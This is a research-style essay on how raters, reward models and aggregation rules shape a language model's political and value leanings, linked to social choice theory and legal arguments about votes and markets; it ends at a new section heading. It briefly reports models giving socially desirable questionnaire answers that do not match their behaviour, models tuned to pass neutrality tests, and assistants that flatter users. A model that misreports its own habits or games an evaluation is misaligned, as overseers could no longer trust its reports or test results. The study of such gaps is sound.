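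In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) found that 66 models agreed most with the left on a Swiss questionnaire designed to match voters with candidates. He then gave leading models the official summaries of 48 Swiss referendums and had them vote on the laws. The eight that regularly voted agreed most with the centre. These eight had agreed with the Social Democrats 4 percentage points more than with the Centre party on the questionnaire, but agreed with them 22 points less than with the Centre party in the referendums.

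A model's position on the questionnaire didn't predict its votes, though eight models are too few to rule out a link. The models may also have memorized some of the results, because the prompts included each referendum's title and date, and GPT-5.4 voted with the winning side in 98% of them. Grok voted yes only three times, opposing progressive and conservative proposals alike, and on a questionnaire such a habit could easily look like an opinion.

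Questionnaires are also poor predictors of models' behaviour outside politics. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, asked models about their habits, such as adding unnecessary disclaimers, and had 151 people rate what the models wrote. The average correlation between the models' answers and the ratings was 0.09, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match. One possible reason, according to *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025), is that models can recognise what a questionnaire is testing and give the socially desirable answer.

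The left lean also appears when models answer in their own words instead of choosing from a list. Stray and colleagues also had Americans rate the answers that models gave by default to charged and neutral questions taken from Reddit. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT 5.4's answers averaged 0.72 among people on the liberal side of an issue and 0.60 among those on the conservative side. For Claude Opus 4.6, the averages were 0.70 and 0.64, and for Grok 4.1 they were nearly equal. But on school vouchers and hate speech, the conservative side rated most models' answers higher than the liberal side did. Polls therefore seem to indicate the average direction correctly for most models, but they are a poor guide to how a particular model leans on a particular issue.

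### Tracing opinions back to raters

Very different groups of raters could have produced the same left-leaning model. Conservative raters who see only liberal answers will pick the better-written one, and the narrow range of answers that Zhang and colleagues found makes this plausible. The model's opinions may also come from a source other than the raters.

A reward model's values come partly from pre-training. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, trained reward models on identical preference data, starting from either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They used them to score every possible one-word answer to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. The Llama versions gave higher scores to words about individual achievement, and the Gemma versions to words about relationships. In an earlier pair of reward models from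 another developer, also trained on identical data, the top answers were "Freedom" for Llama and "Love" for Gemma.

More preference data narrowed the gap between the Llama and Gemma reward models, but it took roughly 100,000 comparisons to make much difference. Reward models based on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from both after that many. A Llama and a Gemma reward model that another team trained on more than 630,000 comparisons still clearly differed from each other, perhaps because that team's method deliberately preserved more of the original model. One-word answers are a narrow test, and the reward models that Christian and colleagues trained themselves were small. But two companies could evidently hire the same raters and end up with models that have different values.

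Company policy also shapes the opinions a model expresses. In July 2025, the White House required government contractors to use "ideologically neutral" AI, and Stray and colleagues report that developers have since tuned their models to do well on tests of neutrality. A model may look centrist in 2026 because of this tuning rather than because its raters were centrist.

Model judges bring in opinions of their own, and telling a judge to stand in for a missing group doesn't reliably help. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) found that this instruction pushed all of a judge's ratings up or down, in a direction that had little to do with the group. Newer models aren't necessarily better at imitating people. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026), models answered survey questions as 640 imaginary Koreans. GPT-6 Sol's answers differed from the real public's by an average of 31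 percentage points, compared with 30 for the much older GPT-4.1 mini.

To isolate the raters' influence, researchers have to change the raters and keep everything else the same. Ali and colleagues came close by training separate versions of seven small and medium-sized models on equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups, who had all rated answers from the same collection. The versions trained on women's ratings wrote answers that scored 3.5 points lower for toxicity, on a 100-point scale, than those trained on men's. Emotional awareness was 4.9 points higher after training on liberals' ratings than on conservatives', and 4.6 points higher after training on White participants' ratings than on Black participants'. Training on ratings of one of these qualities changed only that quality.

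This is good evidence that the choice of raters can change a model, but the changes were small and the experiment didn't measure political opinions. GPT-4o mini did the scoring, and its scores matched human experts' judgments 85% of the time. But if it scores emotional awareness more as liberals would than as conservatives would, the models trained on liberals' ratings would score higher for that reason alone.

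Ali and colleagues also varied how they combined the ratings. Training on every individual rating cut toxicity by 24.2 points compared with no training, while training on the majority's verdict cut it by 15.8. That 8.4-point difference is more than twice the difference between women's and men's ratings. Someone who could examine only the finished models might easily mistake a change in how the ratings were combined for a change in who gave them.

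## Can voting reveal what a group prefers?

In Ali and colleagues' experiment, the method of combining ratings affected a model's toxicity more than the raters' gender did. If reasonable methods lead to different models, it isn't obvious that any of them captures what the raters prefer as a group. Political theorists have long had the same worry about elections, where the problem can arise with as few as three voters.

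Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether to leave a steady job and open a bakery. One possible answer encourages her, another urges caution, and another asks about her savings. Three raters rank them:

| Rater | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Encouragement | Caution | Questions |
| Ben | Caution | Questions | Encouragement |
| Chloe | Questions | Encouragement | Caution |

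Ana and Chloe prefer encouragement to caution, Ana and Ben prefer caution to questions, and Ben and Chloe prefer questions to encouragement. These preferences form a majority cycle, which the French mathematician Condorcet described in 1785. Each rater's ranking is consistent, but whichever answer the developer chooses, two of the three raters prefer the same alternative.

Voting in rounds doesn't help, because the order of the rounds determines the result. If the raters first compare encouragement with caution, encouragement wins and then loses to questions. If they first compare caution with questions, caution wins and then loses to encouragement. A reward model can't represent the cycle either. Each answer wins three of its six judgements, so the Bradley–Terry formula gives all three answers the same score. It therefore predicts an even split on every pair, although the raters split two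 to one.

### Arrow's theorem

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow published a proof that the trouble extends beyond majority voting. He considered rules that turn individual rankings into one ranking for the group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) lists five conditions that one might expect such a rule to meet.

| Condition | What it requires | A rule that fails only this condition |
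|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | The rule works whatever rankings people submit | Majority voting, used only where no cycle can arise |
| Ordering | The result is a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle | Majority voting on each pair |
| Unanimity | If everyone prefers A to B, the group ranks A above B | A fixed ranking that ignores the votes |
| No dictator | No single person's preferences always prevail, whatever everyone else wants | Copying one person's ranking |
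| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The group's ranking of A and B depends only on how each person ranks A against B | The Borda count |

Arrow proved that no rule can meet all five conditions when there are more than two options.

Groups may still have preferences. The theorem concerns rules that must work for every possible set of rankings, and majority voting produces a clear order for many of the sets that actually occur. With only two options, majority voting meets all five conditions.

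Majority voting also works when people disagree along a single line. Suppose the answers differ only in bluntness, and each rater likes an answer less the further it is from her ideal. Duncan Black proved in 1948 that majority voting among an odd number of such raters never cycles, and that the median rater's favourite wins. The bakery answers don't fit on a line like this, because each is somebody's last choice and the middle answer on a line can't be anyone's last choice.

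Votes can still be good evidence about facts, despite the theorem. Condorcet also showed that if voters judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the majority of a large group is almost certain to be right. If each of 101 raters has a 60% chance of spotting the correct answer, their majority will be right about 98% of the time. That figure assumes the raters judge independently, which they don't if they share a habit.

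In *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, Dai and Fleisig (2024) call it naive to conclude from Arrow's theorem that democracy can't rely on direct input from the public. They think the conditions a voting rule should meet depend on the decision it is used for.

In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite separately proved a related theorem about honest voting. Suppose a rule uses people's rankings, without chance, to pick one winner from three or more possible winners. Then either the same person always decides, or a voter can sometimes get a result she prefers by misreporting her ranking.

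The Borda count is easy to manipulate in this way. Suppose one voter ranks four options A, B, C, D, and two others rank them B, A, C, D. With four points for first place, three for second, two for third and one for last, B beats A by 11 points to 10. If the first voter moves B to the bottom of her list, B drops to 9 and her favourite, A, wins. Borda reportedly answered this objection by saying that he had designed his scheme for honest people.

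### Riker's case against "the will of the people"

In *Liberalism against Populism* (1982), the political scientist William Riker used these results to attack the populist idea that government should carry out what the people want. He concluded that populism fails "not because it is morally wrong, but merely because it is empty" (quoted in Ingham, 2013, *Social choice theory, populism, and popular control*).

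Mackie (2009), in *The Reception of Social Choice Theory by Democratic Theory*, sets out Riker's reasons for doubting that voting reveals what a group prefers. Majority preferences may cycle, which gives power to whoever controls the order of votes. Different fair rules may pick different winners from the same rankings. And since strategic voting is always possible, an observer can't infer what the voters wanted from the result.

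Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, give a striking example of rules disagreeing. Their 23 voters rank three options as follows:

| Number of voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

The Borda count, which gives two points for a first place and one for a second, ranks C first with 25 points, then B with 24 and A with 20. Bradley–Terry scores would normally give the same order.

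Instant runoff eliminates the option with the fewest first choices and transfers each of its votes to that voter's next choice. C has the fewest, with six. After its votes transfer, A beats B by 12 votes to 11, so the ranking is A, B, C.

Another rule, ranked pairs, starts from the head-to-head results. A beats B by 12 to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10, and C beats A by 15 to 8. The rule breaks this cycle by ignoring the narrowest win, A's over B, and ranks them B, C, A.

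So any of the options can win, depending on the rule, even if everyone votes honestly and nobody changes her mind. Riker concluded that a result reflects the rule as well as the voters. He still valued elections, but only because they let people remove officials, which he called an "intermittent, sometimes random, even perverse, popular veto".

### Mackie's reply

Gerry Mackie, a political theorist, has replied to Riker in more detail than anyone else. He accepts the theorems but argues that the problems are rare or trivial in practice.

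Early estimates of how often cycles occur assumed that every ranking was equally likely. For three people and three options, 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings (5.6%) then produce a cycle. Mackie points out that this assumption makes cycles as likely as possible. Real voters live in the same world, so their rankings somewhat resemble each other. If rankings depart even slightly from randomness, cycles become rarer as the number of voters grows.

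Newer evidence supports him. Barbaro and Kurella (2025), in *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox*, used surveys from 253 national elections in 59 countries, in which about 424,000 people rated parties or candidates on an 11-point scale. They converted each person's ratings into a ranking and compared every pair of options. No cycle prevented one party from beating all the others in any of the 212 parliamentary elections. A cycle appeared in one of the 41 presidential elections, Peru's in 2011, but it vanished when the researchers corrected for under-represented voters. They also mention two elections in which earlier studies had probably found cycles, Denmark's in 1994 and the American presidential election of 2016.

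Mackie also says that common voting rules diverge in contrived examples but mostly agree on real preferences. The example with 23 voters is indeed sensitive to small changes. If one of the four people who rank the options C, A, B swapped A and B, then B would beat both other options head to head. Ranked pairs and instant runoff would both choose B, and B and C would tie under the Borda count with 25 points each.

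Mackie argues that strategic manipulation might go undetected in any one vote, but it doesn't follow that it could go undetected in all votes taken together. We can therefore know roughly what voters want, even if we can't be certain about a particular election.

Mackie objects to what Arrow's independence condition treats as "irrelevant". In the 2000 American presidential election, voters' opinions of Abraham Lincoln were plainly irrelevant to whether the public preferred Al Gore to George W. Bush. But the condition also rules out using their opinions of Ralph Nader, who was on the ballot. Mackie thinks theorists have never properly justified this, and he reports that nearly all participants in social choice experiments reject the condition.

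Ingham thinks Mackie overstates his case. Surveys can rule out cycles among a handful of parties, but many political choices have endless possible answers. Suppose three equal groups of citizens are dividing a budget, and each wants as much as possible for its own region. An equal split loses to one that gives half each to the first two regions. That split loses to one that gives 60% to the first region and 40% to the third, because both of those regions gain. Every split loses to some other split. More generally, theorists have proved that when options vary in several ways and people lean towards compromise, there is almost never an option that beats all the others.

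Mackie answers that even then, majority voting tends to keep results near the centre of opinion, so any remaining cycles are among fairly similar options. This argument is weaker in the budget case because, as he acknowledges, simple contests over dividing money can be unstable.

Ingham also rejects the lesson Riker drew from cycles. Citizens who vote directly on laws have some control over those laws, whether or not a collective will existed beforehand. Voting can be a fair way to make a decision even if it doesn't reveal one the public had already made.

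### Strength of preference

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen found another way around Arrow's theorem. Arrow's rules use only rankings, which leave out how strongly people feel. Sen (1999), in *The Possibility of Social Choice*, traces this restriction to the 1930s. Utilitarian economists had judged policies by adding up people's gains and losses, until Lionel Robbins and others persuaded them that comparing one person's gains or losses with another's wasn't scientific. "Every mind is inscrutable to every other mind," Robbins wrote. Economists then relied on rankings, which gave them much the same information as ballot papers do.

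With information about how strongly each person feels, a rule can add up everyone's benefits or give priority to the person who is worst off. But Sen proved that the impossibility remains unless these measurements can also be compared between people.

Suppose Ana scores one answer 9 and another 6, while Ben scores them 4 and 6. The first answer wins by 13 points to 12. But Ben may rarely give high or low scores, so that a two-point gap means as much to him as a four-point gap does to Ana. Doubling his scores to allow for this makes the second answer win by 18 to 17. The developer cannot determine from the scores alone whether to double Ben's.

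Sen found, in work cited in the Nobel Prize announcement, that assumptions about whether people's benefits can be compared affect whether a consistent, non-dictatorial rule exists. Gölz and colleagues' estimates of how much benefit training loses also depend on such an assumption, because they put everyone's benefits on a common scale.

Grades such as "good", "acceptable" and "terrible" are a possible compromise. Ranking answers by their median grade meets versions of all five of Arrow's conditions rewritten for grades. Arrow said in 2012 that grading "changes the nature of voting". However, raters have to mean roughly the same thing by each grade. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, if their standards vary widely, grades contain no more usable information than rankings, and a result similar to Arrow's impossibility theorem applies. A single rater's standards can also vary,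 as with the PRISM participant who gave one greeting three very different scores.

Precise comparison may not always be necessary. In the college-admissions example, low-income students clearly had more at stake in hearing about grants than richer students had in getting essay tips. But comparisons like this rely on someone's judgement of what matters in people's lives, as well as on the votes.

### How AI feedback differs from an election

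Riker and Mackie both wrote about electorates. Dai and Fleisig compare the usual theory of elections with RLHF and find that they differ at almost every stage.

| | Election, as usually modelled | AI feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Options | A fixed list of candidates | An unlimited range of prompts and answers |
| Participants | A fixed set of voters | Raters, who may not represent the public |
| What each person judges | Every candidate | A small selection of answers |
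| Result | One or more winners from the list | A score for any answer, including those nobody has judged |

Unlike an election, a reward model has to score new answers, as if officials used this year's ballots to calculate how much the public would like candidates who haven't yet stood for office. The model must also apply its scores to new prompts and, as Halpern and colleagues point out, to people who never gave feedback. The preferences it attributes to the group are therefore predictions about a vote that never took place. Even if the reward model combines preferences fairly, the finished model may not, because reinforcement learning comes between the two.

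These differences weaken parts of Mackie's reply. His evidence against cycles comes from many voters choosing among few parties, while a developer may have few raters for each prompt and countless possible answers. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that if at least three raters rank n answers at random, then

P(at least one cycle) ≥ 1 − c₁e^(−c₂n)

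where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. As the number of answers grows, a cycle somewhere among them becomes almost certain. A similar result holds when some answers are more likely than others to rank highly. Real raters aren't random, and a cycle among poor answers does no harm if another answer beats them all. But answers also vary in length, warmth, frankness and much else, so Ingham's objection probably applies to them more than to political parties.

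Mackie's argument about independence is also weaker for feedback, because a third answer may be only a clumsier copy of one of the others, as in the example of the grieving user, whereas Nader was a real candidate with his own supporters.

Riker's argument about strategic voting also applies differently to AI feedback. Dai and Fleisig consider strategic voting less of a concern when there are very many options and the result is a set of scores. A rater has little idea which future answers her choice will affect. Kleine Buening and colleagues' worst case is a reason not to dismiss the problem, though their example assumes the dishonest rater knows what the others want.

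### Which claims have evidence from feedback data?

*Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) examined a selection of models in a public set of Arena votes and found that GPT-4 beat each of the others. However, the votes broke stricter consistency conditions, so the models didn't fit neatly on a single scale of quality.

*Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar result in a later set of Arena votes. The maximal lottery assigned all its probability to Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was possible only because no other model in the set beat it. This supports Mackie, although the paper also cites several studies that found inconsistent preferences about language models.

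Gemini won overall, but when Khalaf and colleagues separated the votes by the language of the prompt, it did noticeably worse in some languages. A method designed to protect the worst-served language group divided the probability among Gemini and models from DeepSeek, Meta and Anthropic.

Both studies compare models, and each model's record combines votes on many prompts. One model could beat every other overall even if voters' preferences cycled on questions like the one about the bakery. To find cycles among answers, researchers would need the same group to compare every pair of answers to the same prompt.

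Feedback data offer some support for Riker's claim that different rules give different results. In *Hidden Consensus* (2026), three annotators judged the responses to each of 107 prompts. For 85 of the prompts, at least two annotators accepted more than one response. Counting only the top response to each prompt ranked the responses A, B, C, while counting every response that a majority accepted ranked them B, A, C. With three annotators per prompt, one person's opinion can easily decide whether a response has a majority, so larger groups might produce steadier rankings. But Ali and colleagues' experiment shows that the choice of method can affect a trained model as well as a ranking.

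There is much less evidence about strategic behavior, because the studies of rigged votes and dishonest raters used simulations and theory. Mackie's claim that people reject the independence condition comes from experiments on group decisions in general.

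## Why do legal theorists object to reading public values from votes and markets?

Riker and Mackie disagree about what happens when people's preferences are combined, but many legal theorists doubt that what people vote for or pay for shows what a public values, however those preferences are combined. Their doubts about markets matter for AI because companies also learn from what people use and buy.

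### When a vote and a market give different results

Suppose a company can run only one assistant for three customers. Two of them would each pay up to 5 dollars a month for a blunt assistant and nothing for a flattering one. The third would pay up to 20 dollars a month for a flattering assistant and nothing for a blunt one. In a vote, the blunt assistant wins by two to one. If the company instead adds up these amounts, known as willingness to pay, the flattering assistant wins by 20 dollars to 10.

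An economist might defend the second result on the grounds that the third customer could pay the others 6 dollars each to accept the flattery. All three would then be better off than with the blunt assistant. But nothing obliges him to pay, and if he doesn't, the other two are worse off.

Subscriptions show a company only whether each person will pay the set price, not how much they would be willing to pay. At 5 dollars a month, the blunt assistant would attract two subscribers and the flattering one would attract one, as in the vote. At 20 dollars, only the flattering one would attract a subscriber. The flattering assistant would also lead in hours of use if the third customer chatted for three hours a day and the others for half an hour each, although hours partly measure how much spare time people have.

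The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued against using money as a measure of value in *Is Wealth a Value?* (1980). He was answering Richard Posner, a legal scholar who wanted judges to maximise wealth, which Posner measured by what people would pay for things. In one of Dworkin's examples, Derek is poor and ill, and a book is one of his few comforts. He would sell it for 2 dollars, but only because he needs medicine. Amartya is rich and would pay 3 dollars on the off chance that he reads it one day. If a tyrant took the book from Derek and gave it to Amartya, wealth in Posner's sense would rise by a dollar, but Dworkin couldn't see how that made anything better.

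The customer who would pay 20 dollars for flattery may be like Amartya. If the customer has 10,000 dollars a month to spend and the others have 1,000 each, his offer is a smaller share of his money (0.2%) than theirs is of their own (0.5%).

The best reply is that the problem in Dworkin's example is the gap in wealth between Derek and Amartya, and that prices would be informative if people had equal amounts to spend. Dworkin partly agreed. In 1981 he imagined shipwrecked people dividing up an island's resources by auction, each bidding with the same number of clamshells. A developer could similarly give every rater 100 points to spend on the qualities she wants in an assistant. That would show how strongly she feels about each quality compared with the others. But it would also tempt her to exaggerate, and no subscription business has customers with equal incomes.

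Defenders of majority rule argue that every voter should have the same weight. In *Leoni on Voting and the Market*, the Italian lawyer Bruno Leoni likens this to giving everybody a one-dollar bill so that all have the same purchasing power. But he thinks the comparison is misleading, because 49 people who lose a vote to 51 get nothing for their ballots, whereas 49 people with a dollar each can still buy something. This is a good argument for letting users choose an assistant's tone, since no customer has to lose if the company can afford to run more than one version. It doesn't help decide whether any assistant should explain how to make a weapon, because one person's purchase then affects everybody else.

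### Preferences that depend on the law and on what is available

Even with equal incomes, people's choices would depend on what they already had. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Preferences and Politics* (1991) that a government can't simply respect people's existing preferences, because existing law partly shapes them. The law decides who owns what before anyone trades, and people tend to demand more money to give something up than they would have paid to get it, a tendency economists call the endowment effect.

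Suppose the law lets a chatbot company train on private conversations unless the user pays to prevent it, and a typical user would pay at most $2 a month. Under the opposite law, the company has to buy her permission, and she asks for $10 a month. If the permission is worth $6 a month to the company, it will train on her conversations under the first law but not under the second. A legislator can't use her choices to decide which law to pass, because her valuation depends on the law already in force.

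Sunstein (2017), in *Endogenous Preferences, Environmental Law*, applies the argument to the environment. He thinks people's environmental preferences depend on available opportunities, social norms and past consumption, and he believes this helps explain why the public dislikes measures to discourage driving. Past use may also shape what people want from chatbots. The users who protested when OpenAI retired GPT-4o had spent months getting used to it, and some might never have missed an agreeable model if they had started with a less agreeable one.

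According to *Must Preferences Be Respected in a Democracy?* (Ferejohn, 1993), Sunstein would let a democracy override private consumption choices in only three kinds of case. Each has a plausible parallel in AI feedback.

| Reason to override people's choices | An example outside AI | A parallel in AI feedback |
|---|---|---|
| They conflict with a considered collective judgement | The public supports serious broadcasting that viewers wouldn't pay for themselves | Users enjoy flattery but would favour a rule against it |
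| People have adapted to limited options or unjust conditions | Poor people stop wanting what they have never been able to get | Speakers of a small language ask for nothing better than English because no chatbot has served them well |
| A series of choices harms the person over a lifetime | Addiction | A user rewards praise that later leads her to resign from her job |

The political scientist John Ferejohn finds the strongest opposition to Sunstein in what he calls the Burkean view, after the conservative thinker Edmund Burke. Burkeans can accept that laws shape preferences, but they doubt that politicians know what those effects will be, or would choose well if they did. But Ferejohn points out that Burkeans have no particular reason to trust markets or social customs either, since these also shape preferences, in ways that perhaps nobody understands. The view therefore doesn't justify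 leaving everything to the market, and whether to intervene depends on being able to predict the results.

The Burkean doubt is stronger for an AI company, because nobody elected it. Sunstein's argument about addiction supports OpenAI's promise to give long-term satisfaction more weight, but it concerns what a democratic government may do after public debate. It does not justify a general power for companies to decide which of their users' preferences are genuine.

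### Consumers and citizens

People may also want different things from the same decision, depending on whether they think of themselves as shoppers or as members of a community. The philosopher Mark Sagoff gives an example in *The Economy of the Earth* (1988). Disney had planned a ski resort at Mineral King, a wild valley in California. Only a few of Sagoff's students said they would visit the valley if it stayed undeveloped, and many more said they would visit the resort. But nearly all of them said the government should not have allowed Disney to build it.

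A market researcher would have recommended building. Sagoff argues that the students answered as consumers when he asked about their holidays and as citizens when he asked about the permit. A citizen's answer is a judgement about what the community ought to do. That judgement may be right or wrong, and Sagoff thinks it is a mistake to weigh it by how much the citizen would pay to get her way.

The political theorist Jon Elster (1986) reaches a similar conclusion. He contrasts politics as private, secret voting with politics as public action. A shopper can reasonably please herself, because her purchase mainly affects her, but a voter chooses for other people too. Even James Buchanan, an economist who generally favoured markets, expected people to choose differently when voting than when buying. In *Vote et marché*, the French translation of his article comparing the two, Buchanan (1954) suggests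 that someone who knows she is choosing for a group will consult her values more and her tastes less. But because no single voter decides the result, he thought a voter has less reason to choose carefully than a shopper, who will get exactly what she picks.

Sagoff's distinction is less clear than his example suggests. Some shoppers pay extra for fair-trade coffee, and some voters care only about their taxes. Economists can also ask people what they would pay to protect a valley they never expect to see, so the calculation can include at least part of their concern as citizens. And because the students could condemn the resort without giving anything up, their willingness to ski there may have been better evidence of how much they cared.

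Sagoff nonetheless identifies a real ambiguity in feedback data. Users who click a thumbs-up button are reacting to one answer as consumers, while raters who answer the question Coyne suggests for raters with real authority, "Should the system be able to produce this?", are judging as citizens. The same person might enjoy a reply that mocks her local politician and also think that an assistant used by millions shouldn't write such things. A developer could measure how often this happens by collecting both kinds of feedback from the same people on the same answers. If the two often differed, a combined score would measure neither consumer reactions nor citizen judgements.

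### Values that don't fit on one scale

Both of Sagoff's questions have answers, but Richard Pildes, a legal scholar, and Elizabeth Anderson, a philosopher, argue in *Slinging Arrows at Democracy* (1990) that people sometimes have no ranking to report, because the values involved are too different to compare. They describe a town that must cut funding for its schools, fire service or police. The town has committed itself to helping disadvantaged students reach college, arson is endangering lives, and councillors won election by promising better policing. Philosophers call such values incommensurable, meaning that no common unit measures them all.

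Pildes and Anderson don't think the council is therefore helpless or irrational. In their view, democratic institutions give form to values that had no order before. Nou, in *The Possible Dream*, a review of a book on social choice, describes their position as holding that incommensurable values need robust institutions to "help construct a collective will". On this account, a theorist who asks which voting rule best uncovers the town's ranking has asked the wrong question, because the debate and the decision help to create the ranking. (People may also build a preference as they answer a survey, but Pildes and Anderson are concerned with what a community does over years.)

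In *Does incommensurability matter?*, the philosopher Richard Warner imagines a council that funds the police, and parents who ask why its reasons were better than the reasons for funding the schools. If nobody can compare the reasons, the council has no answer, although a democratic government owes one to the people it disappoints. Warner still takes incommensurability seriously. He imagines a policy that would bring economic growth but put a little lead in the drinking water, leaving one infant in every thousand in a small area mentally disabled. He would ask whether we want to be a society that disables children for economic gain, rather than weigh the money against the infants.

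Mackie attacks the argument more directly. He thinks people learn to compare unlike things with practice, as teachers do with essays and budget committees do with jails and parks. A committee member who never formed a view on how to divide money between the two would be failing at her job. Mackie also shows that a group can reach a complete and consistent ranking even if its members can't, with each voter voting only on the pairs she can compare and abstaining on the rest.

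His sharpest criticism concerns cycles. Pildes and Anderson think a council whose majorities go round in a circle can rationally settle on any option that isn't clearly worse than the others. Mackie replies that calling an option clearly worse already compares it with the others. He then gives an example of a cycle in which one option is plainly bad. In terms of the town's budget, 99 councillors might rank the services as follows:

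| Number of councillors | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Police | Fire service | Schools |
| 49 | Schools | Police | Fire service |
| 49 | Fire service | Schools | Police |

The police beat the fire service by 50 to 49, the fire service beats the schools by 50 to 49, and the schools beat the police by 98 to 1. A council that took this cycle as a sign that the values are incomparable might fund the police, even though all but one of its members would rather fund the schools. The Borda count ranks the schools first with 147 points, followed by the fire service with 99 and the police with 51.

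Mackie's example shows that a cycle among voters isn't evidence of incommensurable values, and that votes can rule out some options even when values conflict. It doesn't show that every voter can compare every pair of options. A rater might read two replies to a dying man, one that is honest about his chances and one that protects his hope, and sincerely have no view about which is better. She can call it a tie if the interface lets her, but that would mean the replies are equally good, which she doesn't believe. A reward model will still score both replies and, with enough data from other raters, rank one above the other, even if nobody has decided how to weigh hope against honesty.

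### Does a group need a consistent view?

Buchanan rejected the search for a collective ranking altogether. In *Social Choice, Democracy, and Free Markets* (1954), he objected that Arrow had asked whether a group's choices are rational, which makes sense only for a being with its own aims. In his view, a society has no aims apart from those of its members. Buchanan and his fellow economist Gordon Tullock repeat the point in *Individual Rationality in Social Choice*, a chapter of their 1962 book *The Calculus of Consent*. They treat the individual as the only real decision-maker and think that group rationality requires an "organic conception of the social group".

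If Buchanan is right, votes and markets haven't failed when they don't produce a ranking. In a market, each person trades, and nobody chooses the overall result. Majority voting settles one question at a time, and Buchanan saw some good in voting cycles because they stop one majority from ruling permanently and let a community try a policy and then replace it. Forty years later, Buchanan (1995) argued in *Individual Rights, Emergent Social States, and Behavioral Feasibility* that a group can choose only rules and rights, not a whole state of society, because people always control some of their own behaviour. For AI, this suggests asking the public who should control an assistant's tone rather than which tone they prefer.

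The usual reply is that somebody still has to make certain decisions for everyone, and people can reasonably expect these decisions to make sense together. Legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager (2004) explain that some political theorists want a community's moral choices to be as coherent as one person's, a virtue Dworkin called "integrity". When they studied courts with several judges, Kornhauser and Sager discovered a reason why coherence is hard to achieve, now known as the doctrinal paradox.

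Suppose a developer will train on an answer only if it is true and its tone is acceptable. Three raters judge it:

| Rater | Is it true? | Is the tone acceptable? | Should we use it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Chloe | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each rater is consistent. If the developer asks about truth and tone separately and applies its rule to the majority's view on each, it will use the answer. If it asks each rater for an overall verdict, it will reject the answer by two votes to one. Courts face the same problem when, for instance, a defendant owes damages only if there was a valid contract and he broke it. The judges can vote on each issue or on the final result, and that choice may determine who wins.

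The paradox can also arise in large, ordinary groups. Suppose 70% of a large group think an answer is true, 70% find its tone acceptable, and the two opinions are unrelated. Then only 49% accept it on both counts. The share could be as high as 70% if the same people object to both, or as low as 40% if nobody objects to both. More tests make the conflict more likely. OpenAI's labellers for InstructGPT had three tests, for helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. An answer that satisfied 75% of raters on each test would satisfy only 42% on all three, again if the opinions were unrelated.

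Asking raters separate questions about truth and tone gives the developer a reason for using the answer, even though most raters would have rejected it overall. If the developer asks for an overall verdict instead, it follows the majority but can't give a reason that the majority shares, because most raters think the answer is true and most think its tone is fine. Separate questions make sense if different people are qualified to answer them, such as experts on truth and the public on tone, but the developer still has to choose the tests and decide how to combine the results. Buchanan would see three people who disagree rather than a paradox, but the developer would still have to decide whether to use the answer.

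### What ballot measures leave out

Another disadvantage of asking about one issue at a time is that people can't trade concessions across issues. In *Direct (Anti-)Democracy*, the legal scholar Maxwell Stearns (2012) argues that ballot measures, where voters decide on laws directly, are in some ways less democratic than decisions by an elected legislature. A ballot measure takes one question out of its context and normally produces the result the median voter wants. Legislators handle many questions together, so they can give way on matters they care little about in return for support on matters they care about a lot.

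Imagine three equally large groups voting on two rules for a public chatbot. One rule would stop it from discussing drug doses and the other would stop it from writing violent fiction. The numbers are each group's gain or loss:

| Group | No drug doses | No violent fiction | Both rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parents | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| Nurses | −5 | +1 | −4 |
| Novelists | +1 | −5 | −4 |

In separate votes, each rule passes by two groups to one, although each does more harm than good. If the groups could bargain, the nurses and novelists would agree to oppose both rules, each giving up a gain of 1 to avoid a loss of 5. Buchanan and Tullock make the general argument in *Simple Majority Voting*, another chapter of their book. They write that without vote-trading, people who hardly care about an issue get as much weight as those who care most, and a measure can win 51% of the vote without much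 intense support.

Raters judge pairs of answers one at a time, much as voters decide ballot measures, so they can't offer to accept more cautious fiction in return for franker medical advice. The developer makes these trades for everyone when it decides how much weight to give each reward signal.

Bargaining can also harm groups left out of the deal. Suppose the nurses and novelists each want a different feature that is worth 3 to them but harms each of the other groups by 2. Neither feature would win a separate vote. If the two groups support each other, both features pass, and each group gains 1 while the parents lose 4. Stearns acknowledges that the same committees and vetoes that protect minorities in a legislature also give interest groups chances to demand favours, some of which have nothing to do with the bill.

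Defenders of ballot measures therefore see the lack of bargaining as an advantage. Stearns summarises Elisabeth Gerber's argument that ballot measures let voters bypass interest groups, and that the threat of one can push legislators closer to public opinion. Elizabeth Garrett adds that a voter choosing a candidate must accept a bundle of policies, whereas a ballot measure lets her decide one policy by itself. Tushnet (2012), in *Fear of Voting*, suggests that people's views on how strictly courts should review ballot measures tend to follow their general politics and the kind of measure they picture. Stearns himself thinks that only some questions suit a direct vote. By his reasoning, a single vote is safest when the issue stands alone and nobody has far more at stake than everybody else.

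### Could enacted law supply the values?

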